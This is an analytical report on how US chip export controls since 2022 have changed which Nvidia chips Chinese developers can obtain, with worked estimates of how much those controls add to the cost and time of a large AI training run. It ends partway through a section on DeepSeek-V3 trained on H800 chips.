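# How much chip export controls add to the cost and time of AI training: China's experience since 2022

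## What the controls restrict and which chips China could buy, 2022 to 2026

US export controls require companies to get a government license before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and issued the first set in October 2022. It has since tightened them twice after Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, designed a chip for China that fell just under the existing limits. Chinese developers have kept training large AI models throughout, using weaker chips that remained legal, smuggled chips, chips stockpiled before each ban, and chips made in China. All of these can add expense or delay. How much they add depends first on what Nvidia could legally ship at each date.

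### Chips, servers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. One of these operations on numbers with fractional parts is a FLOP, and engineers rate a chip by its peak FLOP/s, the most it can do each second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits, a format called FP16. The same chip runs twice as fast in the 8-bit format, FP8, but the numbers are less precise. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation adds a 4-bit format, FP4.

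A typical AI server is a machine with eight of these chips, joined by fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. A cluster joins hundreds or thousands of servers over a network. The links inside and between servers make up the interconnect, and their speed is usually given in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers with arbitrary values. The cluster feeds it batches of text or other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, and nudges every number slightly to reduce the error, over and over. The total count of operations is the size of the run. Take a run of 10^26 operations, a total that the developer fixes in advance and that stays the same whatever the hardware. Real runs never reach a chip's peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data, so assume a utilization (the share of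 the peak actually achieved) of 40%. The number of H100s needed to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is then

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A single H100 would need about 8,000 years. Chips that share the work must combine their adjustments at each step before the next step can begin. For a large model, they must also pass intermediate results to one another within each step, because no single chip has enough memory to hold the whole model. Slow links between chips leave expensive hardware idle, which is why the first US rule targeted those links as well as computing speed.

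### October 2022: processing power combined with link speed

Under the rule BIS released on October 7, 2022, a chip needed a license for export to China if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s to and from other chips. The score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever format gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. The H100, for example, scores about 15,800 in both FP16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8).

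Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 far exceeded them. BIS reviewed license applications for China with a presumption of denial, so in practice Nvidia could not sell either chip there.

But a chip needed a license only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links between chips. In late 2022 it began selling the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s, and in 2023 the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Neither lost any arithmetic speed in the formats that matter for training. The slower links were still a disadvantage, though a much smaller one than losing the chips would have been.

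### October 2023: processing power and its density

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped link speed from the test and required a license for any chip with a score, now called total processing performance (TPP), of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and the H800. Within days, the US government told Nvidia to apply the new limits immediately, ahead of the rule's general start date in November. Nvidia could therefore legally sell the A800 to China for only about a year, and the H800 for well under a year.

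The rule also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have combined several small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match a large one. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a license if its density reached 5.92. For chips below the license thresholds, exporters had to notify BIS before shipping if the TPP was at least 2,400 and the density at least 1.6, or if the TPP was at least 1,600 and the density at least 3.2.

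Nvidia responded with the H20, which went on sale in early 2024. Its FP16 speed is 148 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and, on a chip of about 814 square millimeters, a density of 2.9. Both figures are just under the notification band. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it kept the full 900 GB/s links and has more and faster memory, because the 2023 thresholds did not limit link speed or memory. It is good for running existing models but poor for training.

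### 2025: a license for the H20, and its return

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

In April 2025 the US government informed Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its own memory) or interconnect bandwidth. Sales stopped for roughly four months. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company had agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

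By then Beijing had begun to impose its own limits. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card designed for the Chinese market. After that, Chinese developers could not always buy the chips that the US allowed.

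### The H200 opening and its terms

In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory and the same arithmetic speed, so this was a far bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The final terms appeared in the Federal Register (2026) and took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, but Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

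The conditions are demanding. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that its shipments to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer must screen its users, including remote ones. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

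Because the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to pass through the United States before it goes to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff on it there, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese firm could more easily get a license for an H200 in China than in Malaysia.

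BIS then approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to license records released in November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026 and cover both Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they would be enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each taking 100 days.

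### China's restrictions on the H200

Few of those chips had reached Chinese data centers by the fall. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in mid-July as negligible. The same month, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training and should favor Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, attributes these details to the technology publication The Information.

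Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 10,000 H200s, at the same 40% utilization, the run of 10^26 operations would take a little under ten months.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200) to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Even at an assumed and probably low price of $20,000 a chip, that is only 120,000 chips, and Li had found almost no chips moving before the quarter began. Other sellers may have moved much of the stock to Hong Kong, or the sources may have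 overestimated it. Either way, the obstacle was on the Chinese side, because US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and any licensed chip in a warehouse there has already cleared US controls.

On the same call, Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. As AsiaOne noted, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

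### November 2026: remote access under license

A Chinese developer can train on chips outside China by renting time over the internet on a cluster in Malaysia or elsewhere. For four years, the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it.

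Under its own terms, the rule takes effect on publication, which the law firm Morrison Foerster dates to November 19 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the text for public inspection on November 16. BIS dated its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), November 15. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.)

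The main provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. A data center also needs a license to start serving such customers with chips it already has. BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those behind online shops and social media feeds, are exempt.

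"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete the run of 10^26 operations. A developer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the run over many small sites, because the rule counts data centers together if they are networked to share work, as a single training run requires. Large-scale training on rented US chips therefore now depends on a license wherever the chips are, provided that BIS can find out who the customer is.

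Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, from November 19, 2026, to February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese developer with an existing overseas contract may therefore still be training under it in December 2026. Whether all of these older arrangements were lawful to begin with is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions on the point contestable.

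The rule also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are excluded from this requirement. The rule narrows the ways foreign chip factories can show that a chip they make for an outside designer falls outside the controls, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

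### What is legally on sale in December 2026

A Chinese company can legally buy an H200 if it has a US license and Beijing's permission, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip. A buyer's best legal hope is the stock in Hong Kong, which is released in small lots. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 23 to pressure from the US and Chinese governments. Five days later, The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) found no sign of that pressure easing.

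The main new Nvidia product within the thresholds is the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million at a combined list price above $35 billion, or about $12,000 each. Orders do not always lead to deliveries, as happened with the RTX Pro 6000D. Because the RTX Pro 5500 is below the license threshold, its FP16 speed must be under 300 trillion FLOP/s, less than a third of an H200's.

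In the table, speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, and "legally available" refers to US rules only.

| Chip | Legally available to China | Peak FP16 / FP8 | Interconnect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 312 / no FP8 | 600 GB/s | License required; older stock still in use |
| H100 | Never in volume | 989 / 1,979 | 900 GB/s | License required |
| A800 | Late 2022–October 2023 | 312 / no FP8 | 400 GB/s | License required; older stock still in use |
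| H800 | 2023, until October | 989 / 1,979 | 400 GB/s | License required; older stock still in use |
| H20 | 2024–April 2025; under license since summer 2025 | 148 / 296 | 900 GB/s | Nvidia no longer ships it to China |
| H200 | 2026, under license | 989 / 1,979 | 900 GB/s | Nvidia no longer ships it to China; Beijing admits small lots |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Never | 2,250 / 4,500 | 1,800 GB/s | Above the limit for case-by-case review |
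| RTX Pro 5500 | 2026 | Under 300 / under 600 | Standard PCIe slot | Legal to export; large orders placed |

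## How to calculate the cost of a fixed-size training run and the premium on it

A first estimate of a training run's cost is the number of chip-hours it takes (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) multiplied by the cost of a chip-hour.

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × cost per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026) used the same formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on training the models they released. The formula does not include the length of the run in days, so a run on 8,000 chips for 90 days costs the same as one on 16,000 chips for 45 days if the larger cluster achieves the same utilization.

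### The unrestricted baseline

The premium depends on what the run would cost a developer outside the controls. In late 2025 and 2026 such a developer could use Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip slightly newer than the B200. Nvidia lists the FP8 speed of an eight-chip B300 server as 72 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the model has zeros in a regular pattern. Large training runs generally don't use sparsity, so the usable peak is 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s per server, or 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Using the advertised speed in the formula would give half the true cost.

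At 35% utilization, the run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 17.6 million chip-hours.

To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), the developer needs about 8,200 chips, or 1,020 servers. The same run would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s working in FP16 at 40% utilization. The fourfold saving comes partly from the newer chip and partly from the 8-bit format.

The number format used for training strongly affects the cost. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, most developers still trained in 16-bit formats in 2025, while those at the frontier were moving to FP8. The B300 would take twice as many chip-hours in FP16 as in FP8. It is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. If developers learn to train in FP4 at scale, the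 unrestricted cost could fall by as much as two-thirds, and every chip without FP4 would look worse by comparison.

Utilization is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish it. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on H800s, and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. The chips spend much of that phase generating text, which leaves much of their computing capacity idle. If a quarter of the 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the run would take 29 million chip-hours. The baseline of 17.6 million therefore applies to a fairly efficient run with almost no reinforcement learning.

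### What a chip-hour costs

IFP put the median cloud rental price of a B300 server at $41.24 an hour in late 2025, or $5.16 per chip. The run takes 2.2 million server-hours, so it would have cost about $91 million.

Rents have risen since. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. The index put the B300 at $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on November 24. Other indexes differ widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" price of $10.85 four days later. That source deserves less weight, but the gap shows how rough any single rental price is.

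| Rental price of a B300 | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of the 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid Compute index, November 2025 | 4.55 | $80 million |
| IFP median, late 2025 | 5.16 | $91 million |
| Liquid Compute index, end of October 2026 | 7.72 | $136 million |
| Liquid Compute index, November 24, 2026 | 7.19 | $127 million |
| EconoTimes, November 28, 2026 | 10.85 | $191 million |

A reasonable late-2026 baseline is therefore about $127 million, though the figure could be much higher. This uncertainty affects the cost multiplier (the cost under controls divided by the unrestricted cost) less than the dollar figure, as long as both costs come from the same market at the same date.

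### Servers, networking and energy

A rental price combines several costs, and the controls do not raise them all equally. They can make a server several times more expensive in China without changing the price of electricity. Calculating the premium therefore requires looking at each cost separately.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, provides most of the method used here. Earlier estimates, including those in Stanford's AI Index, had multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices. The study instead used purchase prices and added up the component costs of training 41 models, each among the ten largest by computation when it was released. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%. The study also found that the cost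 of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

These shares are approximate. The networking figure is based mainly on one Nvidia reference design, and the ratio of server price to chip price is based on three older chips. Cottier and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times their central estimate for the cost of a run on Nvidia-type chips. They could compare their method with a developer's own figures in only a couple of cases. For Meta's OPT-175B, the logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, while they estimated $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from purchase prices.

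IFP built on this work and assumed that servers account for 71% of the unrestricted cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. For the baseline of $91 million, that is about $65 million, $17 million and $9 million. Under controls each part changes by its own ratio, so

cost multiplier = 0.71 × server cost ratio + 0.19 × chip-count ratio + 0.10 × energy ratio.

The server cost ratio is the restricted developer's spending on servers for the whole run divided by the unrestricted developer's. The chip-count ratio approximates the ratio of networking costs, because each additional chip needs its own share of cables and switches. The energy ratio compares the electricity for the two runs. If the restricted chips also achieve lower utilization, the developer needs more chip-hours, and all three ratios rise. A drop from 35% to 28%, for example, multiplies each by 1.25.

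IFP's split differs slightly from the averages that Cottier and colleagues found. They put networking at 19% of the hardware cost, which is 17% of the total once energy is included. Energy may also be a smaller part of the cost for newer, more expensive chips. If each server draws an average of 75% of Nvidia's figure of about 14 kilowatts, cooling adds 10%, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the whole run costs only about $2 million. Neither correction changes the multiplier much.

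### Why a fivefold markup does not make a run five times as expensive

Suppose a Chinese developer buys smuggled B300 servers at five times the American price. The chips are identical, so it needs the same number of them, the same network and the same electricity. Only the server term changes:

0.71 × 5 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 3.84.

With an example markup of 5, the cost multiplier is about 3.8 and the premium is about 280%. At late-2025 rents, the run would cost about $349 million instead of $91 million. Actual markups vary a great deal by chip and date.

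For identical chips, the premium equals the server share times (markup − 1). Cottier and colleagues left out the data center building, its staff and loan interest, and including such costs would dilute the markup further. If they made up a fifth of the full cost and were no more expensive in China, the server share would drop to 57% and the multiplier to about 3.3.

Weaker chips can add a premium even when they are sold without a markup. If a chip has half the speed of the B300, half the price and the same power draw, server spending stays the same, but the developer needs twice as many chips and twice as much electricity. The run then costs 0.71 + 0.38 + 0.20 = 1.29 times as much as it would on B300s. A comparison of FLOP/s per dollar of hardware would miss this 29% premium. For a run on legal H200s bought at ordinary prices, the premium is roughly 50% under the same model.

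### Buying the hardware or charging the run for its use

"The cost of a run" can mean what the developer pays for the cluster or the share of the cluster's value that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run itself cost $40 million, including energy. The smaller figure is the amortized cost, which assumes the owner will use or sell the chips afterward.

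They based the loss of value on how fast newer chips improve. Their rate was 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so hardware keeps about 72% of its value after one year. For a run that is short compared with the life of the hardware, the formula is approximately

amortized hardware cost = value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10,

where the value is per chip and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

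The baseline assumes a price of $42,000 per chip, about what Epoch AI's chip-price data imply for the GB300, a close relative of the B300. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip price by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include networking. With those multipliers, a chip in a working cluster costs about $85,000, and the whole cluster of 8,200 about $690 million. Over 90 days the cluster loses about 8% of its value, or $55 million. The rent, $91 million, is much higher because it must also cover the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices average about twice the amortized cost.

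A markup matters more to a buyer than to someone who rents, because the buyer has to pay the full price up front. At five times the American price, the servers for this run would cost about $2.8 billion instead of $560 million. The run's true server cost also depends on the resale price. If the developer can sell the used servers in China at the same fivefold markup, its loss over the 90 days is five times the normal loss. If Washington allows the chip in the meantime and the markup disappears, the servers are worth only about $515 million, and the developer has lost $2.3 billion on them. A buyer who expects looser rules should therefore pay less, or rent.

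The rate of depreciation is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, the performance that an average dollar buys rose 49% a year from 2023 through 2025, slightly faster than Cottier and colleagues had assumed, which suggests faster depreciation. The 2026 rental market suggests slower depreciation. B200 rents without a long contract rose 28% between May and November, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a news item of December 4. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, argues that demand for running freely downloadable models keeps older chips valuable for longer than standard accounting assumes. In such a market, a cluster might lose almost no value during a 90-day run, and a Chinese owner's old chips would be worth more than its books show.

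Rental prices avoid some of this trouble because they already include the owner's estimate of future value. But rental prices in one country are a poor guide to gray-market purchase prices in another. IFP assumed that rents for different servers have the same ratios as their purchase prices, which simplifies the calculation and is probably roughly true in the United States.

### The final run and the work before it

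The 10^26 operations cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, make attempts that fail and generate training data. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a model's total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the baseline rises from $91 million to about $200 million.

More recent evidence suggests a bigger gap. Denain and Wu used MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings for their Hong Kong stock market listings to compare each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. The rest includes research that served later models or no model at all, so multiplying the cost of a final run by five or ten doesn't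 give the full cost of developing that model. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and a single run of 10^26 operations at late-2025 prices would have taken nearly two-thirds of that.

If the experiments use the same chips at the same markup as the final run, including them raises the dollar cost of the controls but leaves the multiplier unchanged. The multiplier on the experiments may be lower, though, because a developer can run many small ones on older or weaker chips and save the best chips for the final run. Salaries also lower the multiplier for the whole project. In four projects examined by Cottier and colleagues, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost, including company shares. If staff make up 35% of the unrestricted cost and the multiplier on computing is 3.84, the whole project would cost about 2.8 times as much as it would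 without the controls.

The final run is still the better unit for measuring the effect of the controls because its size is fixed, whereas the amount of experimentation depends on how much a developer can learn from others. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments for this reason, although three companies are too few to tell.

### Comparing at the same date or with the same chip

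A Chinese developer that could buy H100s at the American price in late 2025 would pay no premium over an American developer using the same chips. But an American developer could also have bought GB300s, which delivered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data.

That ratio is too high for most training because Epoch AI measures performance by TPP, the score used in the US export rules, and the GB300 scores highest in FP4. In FP8, the GB300's advantage over the H100 is only about 1.55. The Chinese developer would therefore pay about 55% more for the same FP8 speed, before networking and energy, even without a markup.

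The cost multiplier compares developers at the same date. This is the right choice because if the controls keep a developer on an old chip, the loss of the newer one is part of the cost of the controls. But the multiplier assumes that the unrestricted developer has moved to the newest chips, and IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still used mainly Hopper chips in December 2025. A comparison with new B300s therefore overstates Chinese developers' disadvantage against the clusters that American developers already owned.

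Comparing prices from different dates can produce a large error. In Liquid Compute's index, the rent of a B300 rose 58% in the year to November 24, 2026. Someone who compared the cost of a Chinese run in late 2026 with that of an American run in late 2025 would attribute that whole increase to export controls, although American developers had to pay it too.

The controls may also affect the unrestricted price. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Asian data centers with capacity for Chinese customers were trying to sell it in the United States after the remote-access rule of November 2026, as Stan reported. If this lowers American rents, the multiplier rises even if Chinese developers pay the same as before. B300 rents fell 7% that month, which fits this explanation, but the rule was in force for only the last five days, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand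 Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the wider market. It is too early to tell how much of the fall came from the rule and how much from the wider surplus.

### Prices when chips are rationed

These calculations all assume that a developer who pays the price gets the chips, which Chinese developers could not count on for much of the period since 2022. A company without Beijing's permission, for example, cannot legally buy an H200 at any price.

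Suppose a developer can get only 2,000 B300s, but at the American price. Its cost multiplier is 1, even though the controls lengthen the run from 90 days to a year. If the developer makes the run smaller instead, the cost of a fixed-size run no longer describes the training it did.

If the same developer buys the other 6,200 chips through smugglers at five times the normal price, its average server cost is about four times normal and the multiplier is about 3.1. This leaves out the opportunity cost of the 2,000 cheap chips, which is what the developer could have earned from them if it hadn't used them for this run. Those chips are worth five times their purchase price to other companies in China, so including the opportunity cost brings the multiplier back to 3.8.

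Gray-market prices also come from small sales, so they are a much less reliable guide to the cost of 1,020 servers than to the cost of one. An order of that size could push up the price or be more than any seller can deliver. The list price of a Chinese-made chip can mislead in the same way. IFP expected China to produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, too little to supply every company willing to pay that price.

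Shortages affect American buyers too. Stan, citing supply-chain sources in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, reports that new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. An estimate of the delay that export controls cause a Chinese developer therefore has to subtract the time an unrestricted buyer would also have waited.

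## Chips with slower links: the A800 and H800

For about a year, the best chips Nvidia could legally sell to China did arithmetic as fast as the versions it sold in the United States but exchanged data more slowly. Training on them costs more if they spend extra time waiting for data, or if Chinese buyers pay more for them. How long the chips wait depends largely on how the developer divides the model among them.

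### Three ways to split a model

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of large tables of numbers called matrices. The chips multiply the incoming data by these matrices. The data arrive as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

A developer can split the model by layer (pipeline parallelism). One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and so on. Each group passes only its output to the next, so little data moves between groups. But the last group sits idle until the first tokens reach it, and the first group finishes before the last. Engineers call this idle time the bubble.

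Splitting by matrix (tensor parallelism) causes much more traffic. Each chip multiplies by its own slice of every matrix, and the chips must add up their partial results before continuing. In a standard layer, they do this twice in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and twice in the backward pass, when the chips work out the adjustments. Developers normally keep this traffic inside one server, on NVLink.

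Splitting by expert works only for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token, which saves arithmetic. But the cluster has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then return the results. In a cluster of eight-chip servers, any group of more than eight chips has to use the slower network between servers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes this limit for B300s.

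A slow link causes no delay if each transfer finishes before the arithmetic that runs alongside it. Whether it does depends on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it sends or receives. According to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021), an A100 needs at least 484 operations per byte to stay busy over NVLink and about 5,800 over a 200-gigabit network link. By the same calculation, the minimum over NVLink is roughly 730 for an A800, 1,020 for an H100 and 2,300 for an H800.

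Suppose a developer splits each matrix in a standard layer, 7,168 numbers wide, across eight chips running at their advertised FP16 speeds. For each token, every chip does about 460 million operations and sends about 100,000 bytes. The last two columns of the table compare each chip that has slower links with its original version. The first of these columns assumes that the chips stop computing during transfers, and the second assumes that they can do both at once.

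| Chip | NVLink speed | Transfer time ÷ arithmetic time | Extra time, no overlap | Extra time, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 23% | – | – |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 34% | 9% | 0% |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 48% | – | – |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 107% | 40% | 7% |

The A800 and H800 have equally fast links, but the H800 does arithmetic three times as fast, so it spends more of its time waiting for data. Whether a developer can compute and transfer data at the same time matters even more than how much the links were slowed, because doing so avoids most of the slowdown on either chip.

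### The size of the cuts

Nvidia cut the A800's link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, a change Reuters found on a Chinese distributor's website in November 2022, as The Express Tribune reported. Nvidia did this by blowing tiny electrical fuses that it builds into every chip to switch off defective parts, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The H800 also needed some minor redesign.

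Nvidia did not disclose the H800's link speed, and early press reports disagreed about it. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2023 that Nvidia had cut the speed by about half, to around 300 GB/s, although half of the H100's 900 GB/s would be 450. By May 2023 Reuters had seen documents that gave 400 GB/s, in a story carried by Asia Financial. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which used the chip, later confirmed the cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. That figure is the total for both directions, so each chip can send at 200 GB/s, of which the engineers achieved about 160.

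In the same Reuters story, Naveen Rao estimated that the H800 would slow a system by 10% to 30%. Rao was then chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped companies train models on limited hardware. Another version of the story, The Financial Express' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), added that some costs could double. That claim seems to come from an anonymous source who imagined a chip that took twice as long, forcing a developer to spend "$20 million instead of $10 million". Under Rao's highest estimate, the developer would spend $13 million.

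Tencent expected H800s to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. The comparison was with Tencent's older systems, so it does not measure the H800's disadvantage against the H100.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best evidence of what a skilled team could do with the slowed chip. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million.

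Anyone can check the speed this implies. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two on the way forward and four on the way back:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 327 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip.

The speed was about 343 trillion FLOP/s if we count only the 2.664 million hours of the main training phase. The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues included it, which raised the count from 222 billion to 250 billion operations per token. They reported a speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 432 trillion when they also counted attention operations that the model doesn't need.

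The figures in the two DeepSeek papers are consistent. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported time for the main phase.

A speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s is 39% of the H800's FP16 peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in a 16-bit format on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8 and reached only about 19% of the FP8 peak. But Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so it avoids the expert traffic that makes V3 hard to train efficiently.

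The best comparison uses the same model on both chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that a test of the V3 design in FP8 on 1,024 H100s with full-speed links reached 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip, slightly less than DeepSeek had achieved on H800s more than a year earlier. The slower links may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek's software might have run faster on H100s. But differences in software evidently mattered at least as much as the difference between the chips.

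All this assumes that DeepSeek used H800s, as it claimed. It would have had a reason to hide any H100s, because nobody could legally export them to China. CSIS found the claim credible for V3, citing the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow links. It was less sure about the later R1 model, which some Chinese media said was trained on H100s.

### How DeepSeek hid the slow link

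Each expert layer in V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which are spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

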